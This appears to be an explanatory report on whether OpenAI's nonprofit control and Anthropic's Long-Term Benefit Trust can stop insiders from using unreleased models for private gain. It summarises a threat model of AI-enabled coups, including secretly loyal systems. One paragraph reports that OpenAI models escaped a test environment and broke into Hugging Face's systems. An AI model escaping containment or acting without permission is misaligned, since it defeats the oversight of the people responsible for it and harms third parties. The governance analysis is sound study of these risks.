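# Nonprofit control, charity law and public benefit structures as checks on insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic

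## What insiders could take, and the legal forms meant to prevent it

OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies that build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both have unusual legal structures. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the nonprofit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the company's board.

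Both companies describe these arrangements as a way to keep powerful AI working for the public. It is less clear whether the arrangements would legally stop insiders from using the AI for themselves. Insiders are founders, executives, directors and employees with privileged access to a lab's models, computing power or decisions.

### Capability capture

A lab trains and tests a model for weeks or months before selling access to it, and during that time only a few people can use it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that this exclusive access could help someone seize power. In the past, anyone seizing power needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials or engineers, who could refuse, resign or leak the plan. AI systems able to do the same work would weaken that check, because a leader could replace reluctant helpers with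 copies of a model.

Of the superhuman AI abilities a small group might have to itself, Davidson and his co-authors worry most about weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber-attack. The group's lead could also grow, because a lab whose models do AI research can use its best model to build the next one, and its internal model may pull further ahead of the one it sells. Davidson and his co-authors also describe how the leaders of an AI project could train systems to be secretly loyal to them, and how other people could then come to rely on those systems.

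This argument is about future systems, and no one has yet carried out such a coup. Smaller gains would be much easier to make. An executive with sole use of a model that trades well, finds flaws in other firms' software or plans a lobbying campaign could become rich or influential. Capability capture is any use of a lab's AI systems by insiders to gain power or wealth for themselves, from these smaller gains to a coup.

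Taking a lab's shares or profits is usually easier to detect than using its models for private ends. When an insider takes equity, someone else's percentage falls, and the share register records the change. If the insider runs a model for private ends instead, the company loses some computing time but keeps the model, and the gain appears elsewhere, perhaps in a trading account or an election result.

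Most charity and company law developed around shares and profits. Nonprofit law forbids a charity from distributing its surplus to the people who run it. Company law has detailed rules for sales of control, new shares that dilute existing ones, and deals in which a director is on both sides. Some of this law also applies to how insiders use models and computers, since these are company property and a duty of loyalty covers the use of property. But the remedies work best when a court can put a price on what the insider took.

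From 2019, OpenAI capped the profits its investors could make, and returns above the caps were to go to the nonprofit. In October 2025, the company reorganized its ownership, removing the caps and giving the nonprofit a 26 percent stake worth about $130 billion. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, an account of the deal in the newsletter Obsolete, reports critics' objections that the nonprofit received too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that control of the business should by itself have entitled the nonprofit to between 20 and 40 percent, before any payment for the lost profits. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, suggested that the deal was the largest transfer ever of public value from a charity to private interests. The newsletter also reports real gains on safety oversight, but it doesn't discuss whether executives might put a model to private use.

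Anthropic designed its trust with a similar worry in mind. Its account of the trust starts with externalities, the costs and benefits that a company's dealings impose on people who never agreed to them. Anthropic expects the trust to leave ordinary commercial decisions alone and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that leaders check future models for catastrophic risks instead of prioritizing being first to market above everything else. That example concerns commercial haste, whereas an executive who uses the model for personal advantage is a different problem, which a structure built to resist investors may or may not address.

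### The legal forms and whom they serve

The directors of an ordinary corporation owe fiduciary duties (legal duties of care and loyalty) to the corporation and its stockholders. Anthropic notes that only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Delaware corporate law, which governs both labs, lets these directors consider workers, customers or the public only insofar as this also benefits stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Each of the four forms below changes either the purpose that the people in charge must serve or who can hold them to it.

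A nonprofit corporation has directors but no owners. It can earn money and own businesses but must spend its earnings on its mission. Its directors owe their duties to the corporation and to that mission, which in OpenAI's case is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. Because there are no stockholders to sue a negligent board, enforcing those duties falls mainly to the state attorney general. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, the Delaware and California attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that they would enforce this. At the recapitalization, the nonprofit and the business had almost the same directors. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee whom Obsolete cites, thinks the duty to the mission partly makes up for this weakness.

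In a charitable trust, trustees hold money or other assets for a charitable purpose and may use them for nothing else. They owe their duties to that purpose, and the attorney general is the main enforcer. The Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023) counts religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational purposes as charitable. It allows the purpose to be changed or dropped only by routes in the statute, which cover cases such as a purpose that has become unlawful. Lawyers apply the same idea to nonprofit corporations, on the theory that a charity's assets, or particular gifts to it, carry a similar restriction. The protection this gives against capability capture depends on which property is restricted. For example, a restriction on a donor's gift may not extend to a model that the company trained years later with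 investors' money.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company with stockholders. Delaware created the form in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and one or more public benefits named in its charter. Anthropic's charter names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business, OpenAI Group PBC, takes the same form, but under the attorneys general's terms its directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security.

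The balancing requirement gives the public no rights against the directors. Under the same subchapter, PBC directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. They still owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, and only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue over how directors strike the balance. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders unless its charter or bylaws require publication. In explaining why it added a trust, Anthropic concedes that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public interest without making them answerable to the public.

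Directors who do the balancing also have a safe harbour, a rule that treats them as having met their duties if they inform themselves before deciding, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a sensible person could make. A Delaware court first ruled on the duties of PBC directors on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. A private PBC had raised money from two existing investors, one of which had two designees on the board. The deal gave the investors debt that could convert into shares and raise their holding from about 25 percent of the company to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued the independent committee that had negotiated it. The court applied the safe harbour and dismissed the claims.

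Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that the ruling suggests an informed board without conflicts will have "significant protection and flexibility". They are partners at a firm that advises companies on the PBC form, and Amy Simmerman helped design Anthropic's trust, so they know the subject well and have some stake in it. The case was about dilution and price, so it remains unclear how a Delaware court would treat directors who let colleagues use a powerful model.

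A purpose trust resembles a charitable trust in that it serves an aim and has no named beneficiaries, but the aim need not be charitable. The Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020) makes such a trust valid and provides for an enforcer, whom the trust's own terms can appoint. If no enforcer remains, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, can appoint one, although a person with only a general public interest in the purpose cannot ask it to. (Delaware amended this section in 2025, as Northern Trust's *Delaware Trusts* notes, so the details may have shifted.)

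Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust. Its trustees must use their powers to see that the company combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman 2023), written by the outside counsel who designed the arrangement for Anthropic, explains that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The trust holds special voting shares and does not own the models, so the trustees' duty concerns how they use their votes and other powers. Executives ordinarily have a large say in whether a company goes to court, so those suspected of capability capture could influence whether Anthropic acts against passive trustees.

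### How the two labs arrived at these structures

The forms came in stages, usually as the labs raised more money:

- In 2015 OpenAI launched as a nonprofit. Elon Musk was a co-founder and put in $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).
- In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit, with caps on investors' profits.
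- In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Its first investment documents already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", an early version of the trust.
- In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in its current form. The trustees could elect one of five directors at first, with a majority to follow within four years.
- In October 2025 OpenAI completed its recapitalization. The for-profit arm became a PBC, and the Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove all of its directors.
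- On May 18, 2026, Musk lost his lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure because he had sued too late, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported.
- On November 19, 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. Anthropic (2026) put the total proceeds of the public offering, before expenses, at about $93.5 billion.

Anthropic's listing brought in many new stockholders without giving them much control. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters and that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three seats. At OpenAI, the Foundation owns about a quarter of the business and chooses its whole board. In both companies, a few people hold the formal power to restrain insiders,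 and some of them are insiders themselves.

### One example in three variants

Suppose that a lab has finished training a model well ahead of anything on sale and plans to release it in six months. In the meantime several executives run it on the company's computers for ends of their own. They might do so in any of these ways:

- (a) Secret use. The executives run the model for an investment firm that they own. They tell nobody on the board, and the firm pays nothing.
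- (b) Licensed use. The same firm gets the same access under a written licence. The executives disclose that they own the firm, it pays a fee, and directors with no interest in it approve the terms.
- (c) Political use. No outside firm takes part and no money changes hands. The executives have the model plan election campaigns and draft legislation that would strengthen their own position, and they tell colleagues, perhaps sincerely, that the mission requires it.

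The executives have the same head start over the public in each case, but a court or an overseer would have different facts to judge. Loyalty rules usually target concealment and obvious private profit, and secret use involves both. With licensed use, the directors can point to an informed and disinterested decision of the kind Delaware's safe harbour protects, even though the executives still get a capability nobody else can buy. Political use may leave no payment to trace. Judging it also depends on what the mission means, and a phrase as broad as "the benefit of humanity" makes it easy for executives to argue that they were serving it.

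Observers disagree about how such cases would end. Some think the structures bind insiders, because directors and trustees with a duty to the mission can remove the people responsible, and at OpenAI a state attorney general can step in if they don't. Others accept that these powers exist formally but expect them to fail in practice. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, which predates Anthropic's 2026 filings, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule the trust. A third group thinks the structures protect insiders, because executives who invoke a broad mission that few people can enforce are harder for investors or the public to challenge.

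## The case that OpenAI's nonprofit has enforceable control

The argument that OpenAI's structure can restrain its insiders depends on a chain of legal duties. Directors of the OpenAI Foundation must serve its mission. They choose the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, who supervise the executives. An executive who used a model for private ends would therefore answer first to the PBC's board. If that board did nothing, the Foundation could replace it. If the Foundation also did nothing, the attorney general of Delaware or California could sue its directors for neglecting the mission.

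The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, negotiated many of the present terms in 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) notes that Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Bonta supervises charitable assets in California, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business there. In his *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety.

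### How the nonprofit kept control

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert its nonprofit into a for-profit PBC. Under the plan OpenAI published on December 27, the PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a separate charity working in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC but have no more say over it than any other minority shareholder.

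Opponents took their objections to the attorneys general in the spring of 2025. A coalition that includes a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates made one of the main legal arguments in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits everyone, which is different from building it. The coalition argued that control over how OpenAI develops AGI was so important to this purpose that the nonprofit would breach its duty to the public by giving up that control. On April 9, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations also petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets.

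OpenAI changed course on May 5 and announced that the nonprofit would control the new PBC. Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. On May 15, OpenAI defended the revised plan in a letter to Bonta, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), and told him that the petitioners had serious misconceptions about its charitable focus.

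In a second letter that month, Not For Private Gain described a remaining gap in the revised plan. OpenAI's existing for-profit arm was a limited liability company whose operating agreement put the mission first, whereas PBC directors balance the mission against profit. Unless OpenAI wrote a stronger duty into the PBC's charter, the nonprofit could keep control of a company whose directors no longer had to put the mission first. The final deal included a stronger duty, but only for decisions about safety and security.

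California signed its agreement with OpenAI on October 27, 2025. Delaware announced its decision not to object the next day, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. In Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and three co-authors compared the outcome with the old structure and the abandoned plan:

| | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
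|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's vote | Appointment of PBC directors, a shared power to remove them, and approval of safety and security decisions |
| Can attorneys general oversee the business? | Yes, through the nonprofit | No | Yes, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and 20 agreed terms |
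| Does the nonprofit govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No, beyond the powers above |
| What is the nonprofit's financial stake? | About 2 percent, plus all profits above investors' caps | Roughly 9 to 19 percent, by press reports | 26 percent, plus a right to more shares |

Hedley and co-authors concluded that the deal was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the December 2024 plan. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware was more enthusiastic, saying the agreement kept a nonprofit in control while leaving the company flexible enough to compete (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

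When the deal closed, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the PBC and Microsoft roughly 27 percent, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Current and former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Later reports mostly give the value of its holding, not a new percentage. On December 31, 2025, the Foundation had $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

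The Foundation controls OpenAI through a separate class of shares, and it would keep that control even if new investors reduced its 26 percent stake. Ownership percentages are therefore a poor guide to who controls OpenAI. Fortune (2026) treated them as a measure of control in February, when it reported that the nonprofit had "ceded 74% control" of the business.

### Appointing and removing directors

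The Foundation alone holds these shares, known as Class N stock. Under the memorandum of understanding that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the Foundation's board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the PBC's directors as long as the Foundation holds the shares. The board can also remove directors, but here the memorandum omits the word "sole". Delaware's announcement has the same difference in wording, but Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* described both powers as the Foundation's alone.

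Not For Private Gain reports that Article V of the PBC's charter also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

Investors would find it hard to use this power against the Foundation's wishes. If each ordinary share carries one vote, the other shareholders had 74 percent of the votes at closing and would have needed about nine-tenths of those to reach two-thirds of the total. They would have needed Microsoft's support, because shareholders other than Microsoft and the Foundation held 47 percent. Even if they had succeeded, the Foundation would have chosen the replacements.

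Hedley and co-authors worry that investors could still threaten to remove directors who put the mission first. The power to remove directors could also help against capability capture. If investors learned that directors were letting executives misuse a model, they could remove some of those directors even if the Foundation did nothing.

The Foundation's power over executives is less direct, because the PBC's board hires and fires them. In October 2025 OpenAI adopted bylaws that let the board dismiss the chief executive only if two-thirds of the PBC's non-employee directors agree. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) attributes this to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk. Previously a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough, as when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023. The PBC's board now appears to have eight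 non-employee directors, so six would have to agree.

The Foundation could get around this rule by replacing PBC directors who refused to act. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would have to remove several of their own members from it. OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and the business advancing together and avoids "fragmented governance". Hedley and co-authors reply that if these directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to hire and fire is effectively meaningless. Some critics call the Foundation's control an illusion.

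### Vetoes over the charter and asset sales

Under the California memorandum, the PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

- change its corporate governance guidelines;
- change the article of its charter that states the mission;
- agree to a "deemed liquidation event" (usually a merger or a sale of the company) or sell material assets of the group as a whole;
- issue more Class N stock;
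- create other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for certain stock issued in acquisitions;
- change its charter or bylaws in other ways that would disproportionately harm the Foundation's Class N rights.

These vetoes make it harder for executives to escape the Foundation's control by rewriting the rules or moving the business elsewhere. For example, if executives tried to transfer OpenAI's main models to their own company, the Foundation could argue that this was a sale of material assets. The vetoes are less useful against the licensed use described earlier, in which executives' own firm pays for early access to a model, because OpenAI would still own the model and a single customer's licence is unlikely to count as such a sale.

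Conflict-of-interest rules are more likely to apply to that licence. The memorandum requires OpenAI to maintain "robust" conflict policies. The PBC must have committees for audit and risk, compensation, and nominations made up only of independent directors, and a majority of its board must be independent. The board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise that independence.

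OpenAI already does business with companies in which its insiders have a stake. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical audit marking a year since the deal, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all personally held stakes in Cerebras. The audit treats the contract as part of a pattern of self-dealing. The memorandum does not prohibit such contracts, so whether one is improper would depend largely on what the insiders disclosed and who approved it.

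### The mission-only rule

On safety and security issues, OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This rules out the balancing that PBC directors ordinarily do. The memorandum cites Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a company's charter to change the usual rules on how a board manages the business.

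The ban on "any other interest" matters for capability capture because insiders may want something other than profit for stockholders. A director who let a colleague keep using a dangerous model out of friendship, or in return for political help, would be considering an interest that the charter excludes. The safe harbour for directors who balance competing interests would be a poor fit for such a decision, because the directors are not allowed to balance interests when making it.

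The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue, and OpenAI has not published its interpretation (Not For Private Gain, 2026). An executive's secret use of a powerful unreleased model would fit the ordinary meaning of a security problem, but whether political use would is less clear. In 2025, Hedley et al. regretted that the rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with the mission. Executives who had a model draft legislation in their favor could argue that this was a policy matter, on which the PBC's directors may balance interests in the usual way.

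The memorandum also requires the PBC's mission to be identical to the one in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation at the time of the deal. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune that changes to OpenAI's mission statement signal that it puts profits above the safety of its products. *OpenAI Report Card* likewise objects that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety. The directors still have a separate duty to decide safety questions based only on the mission, but a vaguer mission gives them more room to interpret it.

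The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 document separate from the PBC's corporate charter, is more specific. In it, OpenAI commits to avoiding enabling uses of AI that unduly concentrate power, which comes close to describing the more serious forms of capability capture. The memorandum requires the PBC to publish the OpenAI Charter, which describes the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions".

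The OpenAI Charter's principle on concentrating power has weaker legal force than the mission-only rule. In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. Hedley and co-authors note that this promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. The same reasoning applies to the principle on concentrating power, though an attorney general could still cite that principle as evidence of what the mission means.

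### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its members owe their duties to the mission when they serve on it, because it is a committee of the Foundation's board. The chair cannot be a director of the PBC, but can attend all PBC board and committee meetings and receives the information that PBC directors regularly get.

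The committee's authority comes partly from a written decision of the nonprofit's board, dated September 15, 2024, that gives the committee oversight of safety and security practices in model development and deployment. The memorandum also provides for a contract between the Foundation and the PBC that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published the decision or the contract, but it must give the contract to Bonta.

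Halting a release would not help much against capability capture. If executives are already using a new model for themselves, keeping it from the public extends their head start. The committee's authority over model development is more useful, since insiders would be using the model before its release. The committee could plausibly require OpenAI to log every use of an unreleased model, restrict which employees can run it, or let outsiders check how those employees use it. Whether the committee could insist on these measures if the PBC objected depends on the unpublished contract.

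The Foundation also has its own right to see and use OpenAI's technology. The PBC must give it, free of charge, the staff, research and AI models it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This could make executives' access less exclusive, because people working for the Foundation could examine the same models. But it could also give access to another group of insiders, whose use would be limited mainly by the requirement to serve the mission.

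There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs it, testified in May 2026 during Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. Its requests for information had led to delays on many other occasions, and Kolter said the company had not pushed back. The testimony, which Not For Private Gain quotes, suggests that OpenAI treats the committee's requests as binding. As far as the public knows, the committee has not yet had to enforce a decision that executives resisted.

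The committee's role in the most serious known incident is less clear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says the committee will oversee its investigation, but Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs. California's attorney general is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Although the incident involved models acting without permission rather than insiders enriching themselves, the committee would need much the same information about internal use of the models to detect either one.

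### The legal force of each document

The California memorandum is a signed agreement that either side can ask a court to enforce. Both sides accepted the jurisdiction of the San Francisco Superior Court over disputes, so OpenAI could not easily argue that a California court has no authority over a Delaware nonprofit. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The agreement sets no fines or automatic penalties, so Bonta would have to persuade the court to order a remedy.

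The memorandum is between Bonta and OpenAI, Inc., the Foundation's legal name. Many of the terms concern the PBC, which is not a party. If the PBC failed to meet one of them, Bonta's most direct claim would be that the Foundation had not made it comply. His promise not to object to the recapitalization depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. If he found that OpenAI had withheld something important, he could argue that the promise no longer held.

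Delaware's Statement of No Objection instead records Jennings's decision not to oppose the transaction, which she conditioned on OpenAI's commitments. Its terms are nearly the same as California's, judging by the paragraph-by-paragraph comparison in Not For Private Gain's review. California added promises about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in the state. The Delaware Department of Justice's summary of the commitments lacks California's terms on which court hears disputes and how the agreement ends.

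If OpenAI broke a commitment to Delaware, Jennings would therefore probably rely on the state's existing charity and fiduciary law, and use the commitment as evidence of what that law required. This is still a substantial power, because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation and its directors owe duties under Delaware law whether or not they signed anything. Jennings has said her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom" on the public's behalf.

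The PBC's charter binds the company and its directors directly. *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that Delaware approved it on October 28, 2025. The charter contains the mission-only rule and the Foundation's Class N rights, so both would stay in force even if OpenAI and Bonta agreed to end the memorandum. The Foundation could later consent to changing them, after giving the attorneys general notice.

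Not For Private Gain identifies both losses and gains in oversight compared with the structure before 2025. The attorneys general supervise charities, so they lose some oversight because the charity now manages less of the business. But they gain specific promises to enforce and regular meetings where they can ask about them. They could intervene if the Foundation kept PBC directors who undermined the mission, or if the SSC failed, for commercial reasons, to stop a dangerous release. If an executive misused a model, the equivalent claim would be that the Foundation's directors knew and did not act.

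### How OpenAI has carried out the terms

Not For Private Gain checked 20 of the commitments in early September 2026. It rated OpenAI compliant on five, including the Foundation's continued hold on Class N stock and the SSC's power to halt releases. It presumed compliance on eight more, often because it had no public sign of a breach. It judged three potentially noncompliant: the mission-only rule, the resources that the PBC owes the Foundation, and the independence of the PBC's board. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group had opposed the restructuring and was working from public information, while Bonta and Jennings can ask OpenAI for more.

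OpenAI has not confirmed that the SSC's unpublished contract with the PBC remains in force, so the coalition could only presume compliance. The coalition found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help the committee oversee the PBC, although the Foundation had hired staff to make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors, and OpenAI employs thousands of people. In the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety, even though the nonprofit has the final say on safety.

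OpenAI has met the requirement on separate directors. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, and the deal gave OpenAI one year to find a second such director. On September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. Christiano also joined the SSC and attends PBC board meetings as a non-voting observer. In announcing the appointment, the Foundation said the attorneys general had helped strengthen its governance.

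Christiano's public statement suggests some independence from the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano added that joining did not mean endorsing OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by behavior that outsiders can verify.

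Two of the 11 directors cannot outvote the other nine. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum under the memorandum, since those nine still sit on both boards. Kolter and Christiano may also be a minority on the SSC. When Kolter joined it, OpenAI listed Taylor, D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman among its members, and all four now sit on both boards. They must put the mission first when they act for the Foundation, and the memorandum requires annual training to help them separate the two roles. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide that training.

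The PBC must also report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. It had not published a report when Not For Private Gain completed its review, and the first was due around late October 2026. The coalition asked OpenAI to explain in that report when the SSC had used its powers, what resources the committee had, and how directors with two roles handled conflicts between them. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to disclose who can use its models before release and for what purposes, which readers would also need to know to judge whether insiders were taking capabilities for themselves.

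## The case that Anthropic's trust can restrain its founders

The case that Anthropic can restrain its founders rests on who elects its board, since it has no nonprofit parent and no attorney general supervises it as a charity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of the seven directors, and the board selects and oversees the chief executive, as Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. If a founder used an unreleased model for private ends, those four directors could remove the founder from management without the other three's votes. If the four did nothing, the trustees could replace them.

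On paper, Anthropic's trust is more separate from the company than the OpenAI Foundation is from OpenAI's business, since the foundation and the business have overlapping boards. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter account of the company's final prospectus, reports that Anthropic's trustees are a separate body from its directors and choose their own successors.

### Trustees without a financial stake

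Anthropic wanted its directors to balance profit and public benefit when a decision would affect people far beyond the company. Stockholders are poorly placed to enforce that balance because they gain from the profit. Morley and colleagues therefore gave a purpose trust the votes to elect most directors, so the trustees have no beneficiaries who want the trust's property to grow in value.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83 reported in *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Dismissing a founder could push the share price down. That gives directors and employees with shares a reason to put up with misconduct, which the trustees don't have because they would lose nothing.

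Anthropic has separated the trustees from its shares, which removes one inducement, but an insider who had captured a powerful model could offer others, such as early access to the model or help with a political cause. The trustees' duty to the trust's purpose would forbid them from trading a vote for such a favor, but they would still have to refuse it.

Anthropic writes in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, that the trust should help ensure that management "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation". This standard is looser than OpenAI's mission-only rule, but an executive's private gain is not among the goals that Anthropic's directors balance. A director who knowingly let an executive run a model for a private investment firm would be helping neither the stockholders nor the public, and the trustees would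 have good grounds to act. They would find it harder to act against the political use described earlier, because executives could defend it as part of the mission.

Trustees have no direct power over the models and cannot order an engineer to cut off an executive's access. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's S-1 denies them any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Given the limits in the S-1, trustees would probably have to stop a decision through the directors, though the company must notify them before it takes certain major steps.

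The directors whom the trust elects have the same legal duties to the corporation and its stockholders as the rest of the board. They are not the trust's delegates, and they may disagree with the trustees about a particular executive. The trustees can advise these directors and try to persuade them. If that fails, the trustees' remaining option is to remove the directors.

### Who the trustees are

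The trust has five seats for trustees. The existing trustees fill vacancies by majority vote, after giving advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Terms last a year, and trustees can renew them indefinitely. Under these rules, the founders cannot appoint or dismiss trustees. But the notice gives the committee's members, who include a founder, a chance to argue against a candidate.

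Short terms may put some pressure on individual trustees. A trustee who wanted to confront the founders would need support from colleagues, both to win the argument and to serve another year.

In October 2026, just before the company went public, four people were serving:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to be a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
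- Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. He also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on national security.

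The fifth place was empty. Anthropic had announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had joined, but he was no longer among the trustees Lichtenberg listed in October. Shah had praised his background in law and governance, which would have helped trustees decide whether a director's conduct justified removal.

Anthropic intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

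That criticism is weaker for capability capture than for other risks. Noticing that a model has dangerous abilities takes technical knowledge, but judging whether executives have abused their positions is closer to the regular work of boards, regulators and central banks, and several of the trustees have experience of such institutions. The trustees would still need help to understand how someone had used a model, and they might get most of it from the company's own staff.

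### How the trust got its majority

The trust had one board seat in 2023. Morley and colleagues explained that it would gain a second and then a third as time passed or as the company reached certain fundraising milestones. One milestone was $6 billion in total funds raised, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an online post about charter documents its author obtained from Delaware. Anthropic's board decided when the company had reached that milestone. By November 2024, Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion, according to a figure quoted with the post.

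The board later grew to seven seats. Zinner reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, under the charter Anthropic used as a private company. On April 14, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. After his appointment, directors elected by the trust held four of the seven seats.

Their majority soon lapsed. Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The seat was still empty in late October, when the board had these members:

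| Who elects the seat | Directors in October 2026 |
|---|---|
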